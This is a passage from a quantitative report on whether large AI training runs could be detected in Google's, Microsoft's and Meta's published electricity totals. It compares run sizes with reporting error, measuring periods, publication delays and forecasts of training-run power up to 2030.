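| Estimates make up 5% of the total and are 15% off | 0.9% | 0.39 TWh | 0.33 TWh | 0.22 TWh |
| Estimates make up 10% of the total and are 20% off | 2.1% | 0.90 TWh | 0.76 TWh | 0.51 TWh |

The middle case is a reasonable central estimate. Google's apparent correction of 0.8 to 1.5 percent is close to it or slightly larger, while Microsoft's unchanged totals would fit the first case better. None of the cases includes a change in the reporting boundary, which could add more than 1 TWh in a single year.

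The 100 MW run uses less electricity than the reporting error in the middle and last cases, though only slightly less at Meta in the middle case. If the companies meter almost everything, the run uses more than the error. The 90-day gigawatt run uses 2.4 to 4.2 times as much electricity as even the highest error in the table, and the year-long run uses roughly 10 to 17 times as much. Ordinary reporting error is therefore very unlikely to hide the full energy use of either gigawatt run.

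The result for the 90-day gigawatt run is less clear if the run mostly replaces other work. In the earlier example, where 22 percent of its energy was additional, the run added 0.48 TWh. That is above the middle estimate of the error at all three companies but below the highest estimate.

More accurate reporting would do little to help an outsider recognize such a run in the growth of a company's electricity use. Microsoft's growth residual of about 1.1 TWh is calculated from its published totals, so it already includes any reporting errors that change from year to year. If each total has an independent error of 0.9 percent, removing those errors would reduce the residual only to about 1.0 TWh.

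## Shorter measuring periods and the coming years

A 90-day training run takes a small share of a company's yearly electricity partly because the yearly total also covers the other 275 days. During the run, 1 GW is about 20 percent of Google's average fleet power, 24 percent of Microsoft's and 35 percent of Meta's. Over the year, the same run takes 5, 6 and 9 percent of their electricity. Based on Meta's smaller 2024 total, its share would be 48 percent during the run and 12 percent over the year. These shares will probably rise, because the power used by training runs has been growing faster than the companies' electricity use. How fast they will rise is much less certain, and the largest documented runs are already behind the best-known forecast.

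### One run in yearly, quarterly, monthly and daily totals

Microsoft publishes only yearly totals, so the table divides its fiscal 2025 electricity evenly over the year. It assumes that the run falls within one quarter and lasts through the entire month and day shown. The last column assumes that the company grows smoothly at its fiscal 2025 rate of 24 percent a year.

| Period | Microsoft's electricity | 1 GW run | Share, 1 GW | Share, 100 MW | Growth since the previous period |
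|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 37,026 GWh | 2,160 GWh | 5.8% | 0.6% | 7,200 GWh |
| Quarter | 9,257 GWh | 2,160 GWh | 23.3% | 2.3% | about 500 GWh |
| 30 days | 3,043 GWh | 720 GWh | 23.7% | 2.4% | about 55 GWh |
| Day | 101 GWh | 24 GWh | 23.7% | 2.4% | 0.06 GWh |

Almost all of the increase in a run's share of the company's electricity comes from moving from annual to quarterly totals. A shorter period can multiply that share by at most 365 divided by the run's length in days, which means about a fourfold increase for a 90-day run and no increase for a year-long one. Monthly and daily totals mainly help to date the run. They also help when a 90-day run is split evenly between two quarters. Such a run uses only 12 percent of the electricity in each quarter, but any 90-day run fills at least one whole month.

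Over shorter measuring periods, the run's electricity use rises much more relative to the company's growth than relative to its total use, because the company has less time to grow between one period and the next. The gigawatt run equals 30 percent of Microsoft's growth from one year to the next, but about four times its growth from quarter to quarter and 13 times its growth from month to month.

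Real growth is less smooth than that. Two more buildings began operating at Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta in June 2026, adding about 265 MW of average power, assuming 70 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.2. That would raise a monthly total more than the start of a 100 MW training run would. If warmer weather raised Microsoft's average PUE from 1.15 in winter to 1.20 in summer, its data centers would also use 4 percent more electricity for the same computing.

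Shorter measuring periods also don't correct for displaced work. If only 22 percent of the gigawatt run's power is additional, as in the earlier example, the run raises Microsoft's power use by about 5 percent on each day it lasts, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a warm month or a new building.

### The wait for a total

Microsoft released its figures for the year to June 30, 2025, in *Responsibly building the AI future* (Smith and Nakagawa, 2026) on July 9, 2026, 374 days after the year ended. A training run that took up the first 90 days of that fiscal year would have ended 649 days before the release.

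| Company | Delay after the year ends | Longest wait after a 90-day run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 6 months | about 15 months |
| Meta | 11 months | 20 months |
| Microsoft | 12 months | 21 months |

If the power drawn by the largest training runs grows 2.2-fold a year, it will roughly quadruple during a 21-month wait for published totals. The developer will probably have released the model long before the wait ends. Monthly totals published on the same schedule would show more precisely when a run took place, but they would not reveal it any sooner. Faster publication looks feasible because the companies take most of their data from meters and utility bills.

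### How fast the share grows

From one year to the next, a run's share of the yearly total changes by this factor:

growth in run power × growth in run length ÷ growth in fleet electricity

Suppose that runs stay the same length, run power keeps growing 2.2-fold a year and fleets grow 25 to 37 percent a year, roughly the range of the latest figures from Google, Microsoft and Meta. The share would then grow by a factor of 2.2 ÷ 1.37 = 1.61 to 2.2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.76 each year, and would increase tenfold in 4.1 to 4.9 years.

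The result is sensitive to the growth in run power.

| Basis for the growth in run power | Run power | Fleet | Yearly factor for the share | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the 2025 forecast | 2.6-fold | 25% | 2.08 | 3.1 |
| Past training runs | 2.2-fold | 25% | 1.76 | 4.1 |
| Past training runs | 2.2-fold | 37% | 1.61 | 4.9 |
| Past AI supercomputers | 1.95-fold | 37% | 1.42 | 6.5 |
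| Largest sites planned to 2028 | 1.6-fold | 37% | 1.17 | 15 |

The largest training runs in late 2026 will probably use 0.5 to 1 TWh each, or 1.3 to 2.5 percent of the electricity of a company that uses 40 TWh a year. A tenfold rise in a run's electricity use would bring that share to between 13 and 25 percent, which would happen in about 2031 if the past trend for training runs continues. If runs also got 15 percent longer each year, the tenfold rise would take 3.3 to 3.8 years.

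### The forecast for 2030

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. They used the same division as EPRI's simplified account of past growth, but with a range for each input.

| Input | Assumed growth per year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) | Trend since 2018 |
| Energy efficiency | 33 to 52% | Past trend, with or without a switch to 8-bit arithmetic |
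| Run length | 10 to 20% | Slower than the past 26 to 50%, because many runs already exceed 100 days |

The researchers drew random values from these ranges many times, in a Monte Carlo simulation. In the median result, power grew 2.6-fold a year, and 80 percent of the results were between 2.2 and 2.9. EPRI describes the starting point as around 100 MW in early 2025, but the published range fits the trend line's 80 MW better. Five years of growth at those rates gives 4.1 to 16.4 GW from 80 MW, and 5.2 to 20.5 GW from 100 MW.

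The range understates the real uncertainty because it accounts for uncertainty in the three growth rates but not for whether anyone can supply the power, which Epoch AI says it did not model in detail. The inputs also affect one another. A developer that cannot make its runs longer may build a bigger cluster, as the forecast assumes, or settle for less computation.

The white paper also gives a lower estimate, based on the peak power of leading AI supercomputers, which has grown 1.95-fold a year as measured from their hardware. At that rate, the same 80 MW would grow to about 2.3 GW in 2030, just over half the low end of the main range.

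### The forecast against fleets in 2030

The forecast is for peak power, including cooling. At 70 percent average utilization, runs that peak at 4 and 16 GW would average 2.8 and 11.2 GW. EPRI calculates that runs would last 200 days by 2030 if their length grew 15 percent a year. At that length, the two runs would use 13 and 54 TWh.

The table compares them with each company's latest total after five more years of growth at 25 to 37 percent.

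| Company | Fleet electricity in 2030 | Share of the 4 GW run | Share of the 16 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 198–314 TWh | 4–7% | 17–27% |
| Google | 133–210 TWh | 6–10% | 26–40% |
| Microsoft | 113–179 TWh | 8–12% | 30–48% |
| Meta | 76–120 TWh | 11–18% | 45–71% |

The low end of the forecast is plausible for any of the four companies, but the high end is not. At 25 percent growth, Meta's fleet would average 8.6 GW in 2030, less than the 11.2 GW the larger run would need. Google could supply that run only by using about half to three-quarters of its fleet's average power. A 16 GW run would need either a fleet that had grown much faster than these have so far or several companies' fleets at once.

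Fleets could also grow more slowly than the table assumes. The four companies used about 170 TWh in 2025 and would use 520 to 820 TWh in 2030 at the table's growth rates. Ritchie reports in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the International Energy Agency's base case has all the world's data centers using 945 TWh that year, about twice as much as in 2025. At the top of the table's range, the four companies alone would use nearly 90 percent of that. If Google's electricity use only doubled, the 4 GW run would use 15 percent of it instead of 6 to 10 percent. The hyperscalers have been growing faster than the rest of the industry, so their growth will probably fall between a doubling and the table's rates.

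A run can use a large share of a company's electricity and still be hard to recognize. If Microsoft's growth stays as unpredictable in percentage terms as it has been, the 4 GW run would use three to four times the typical growth residual in 2030. If 22 percent of that energy were additional, the run would add less than one typical residual to Microsoft's electricity use.

### Why the trend may not hold

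Developers also use their chips for experiments and for serving users, which leaves fewer for the final training run. When GPT-5 broke the trend toward larger pretraining runs in 2025, the computing power went to those uses and to reinforcement learning. Growth in reinforcement learning would not shrink the final run, which includes that stage. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require ten times as much computing capacity each year, which he called unrealistic. A release every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing about fivefold a year.

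Money does not seem to be limiting the growth of training runs. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. EPRI expects the power bought per dollar to stay roughly constant, so the power available to these developers should grow about as fast as their spending. The power used by a training run could grow 2.2-fold a year and still be a shrinking share of that total. The growth of runs depends instead on how developers divide their chips, and they disclose little about that.

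Training data may also run short. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028 but estimates that the developer would have less than a quarter of the data needed. A shortage like that makes extra computation less worthwhile.

Site size is a more visible limit. In early November 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest AI data center by 2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power. That is 2.2 times the 1,037 MW of Amazon's New Carlisle site, the largest then operating. Reaching it by mid-2028 would mean growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. With cooling, the Wisconsin site would peak at around 2.7 GW, so a 4 GW run would need at least two of the largest sites. The five largest planned sites would total less than 12 GW.

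The total for 2030 could exceed these plans. Epoch AI generally counts a planned site only once construction has started, and its *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years. Many sites that will open in 2029 may therefore not be on the list yet. But proposals further from construction should count for much less than their planned power. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power. By that estimate, only a quarter of the planned power will be in use.

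Developers can also spread a run across linked sites. Ostrovsky expects companies to link data centers by fiber-optic cable when they need more power than one plant can supply. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. In an October 2025 report, Epoch AI outlines a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. If several companies operate the sites, each company's electricity total includes only part of the run's consumption.

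Epoch AI now estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, compared with 14 to 15 months in the 2022 analysis. Frontier runs have been getting about 40 percent longer each year since 2020 and would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If developers respond with bigger clusters, the power each run draws will grow faster, but the energy it uses will not. If they accept less computation, a run's share of the company's yearly electricity use will grow more slowly.

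The share would also grow more slowly if the fleet grew faster. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because chips get 40 percent more efficient each year, the power the new chips need grows about 1.8-fold. If Microsoft's yearly increase in electricity use grew at that rate, its total use would rise 35 percent in fiscal 2026 and 47 percent in fiscal 2027. If a training run's electricity use grew 2.2-fold in the second year, its share would then grow only 1.5-fold. Financing might prevent the fleet from growing that fast. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their operations bring in.

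### Whether the forecast is on track

Site capacity has kept up with the forecast. The record for IT power at a single site has grown about 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, and Colossus 2 could already supply a run with a peak of 1 to 2 GW, the size forecast for 2028. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected that no site would overtake Colossus 2 in computing capacity until October 2027, and that two much larger sites would follow within three months.

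If the peak power of the largest training run grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from 80 MW, it will reach 390 to 670 MW at the end of 2026. The highest documented peak is still the 150 MW of xAI's 2025 cluster, and Epoch AI has added no larger run to its database since. Missing information surely explains part of the gap, and EPRI notes that data on published models lag the start of current runs by at least several months.

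Less direct evidence is more favorable to the forecast. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, 2.6 times as many as Grok 4. Training one of them on GB200 chips would use about 0.7 TWh. Over 100 days, the run would average 300 MW and peak at around 430 MW, just inside the forecast range. Over 200 days, it would peak at half that, well below the range. The developers of these models have not published the figures, so the estimate does not confirm the forecast, but it is a reason to treat the low end as still possible.

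The choice of starting point changes how much growth the forecast still requires by early 2030.

| Largest run's peak at the end of 2026 | Yearly growth needed for 4 GW | Yearly growth needed for 16 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MW, the documented record | 2.9-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 430 MW, from the forum estimate | 2.1-fold | 3.2-fold |

Even a 4 GW run would require the fastest growth in the original range if we start from the documented record, though slightly slower growth than the past trend if we start from the forum estimate. A 16 GW run would require growth above the forecast's range from either starting point, and now looks unlikely by 2030. It seems more reasonable to expect a run of 2 to 4 GW, which would use about 3 to 10 percent of Google's electricity that year if it lasted 200 days.
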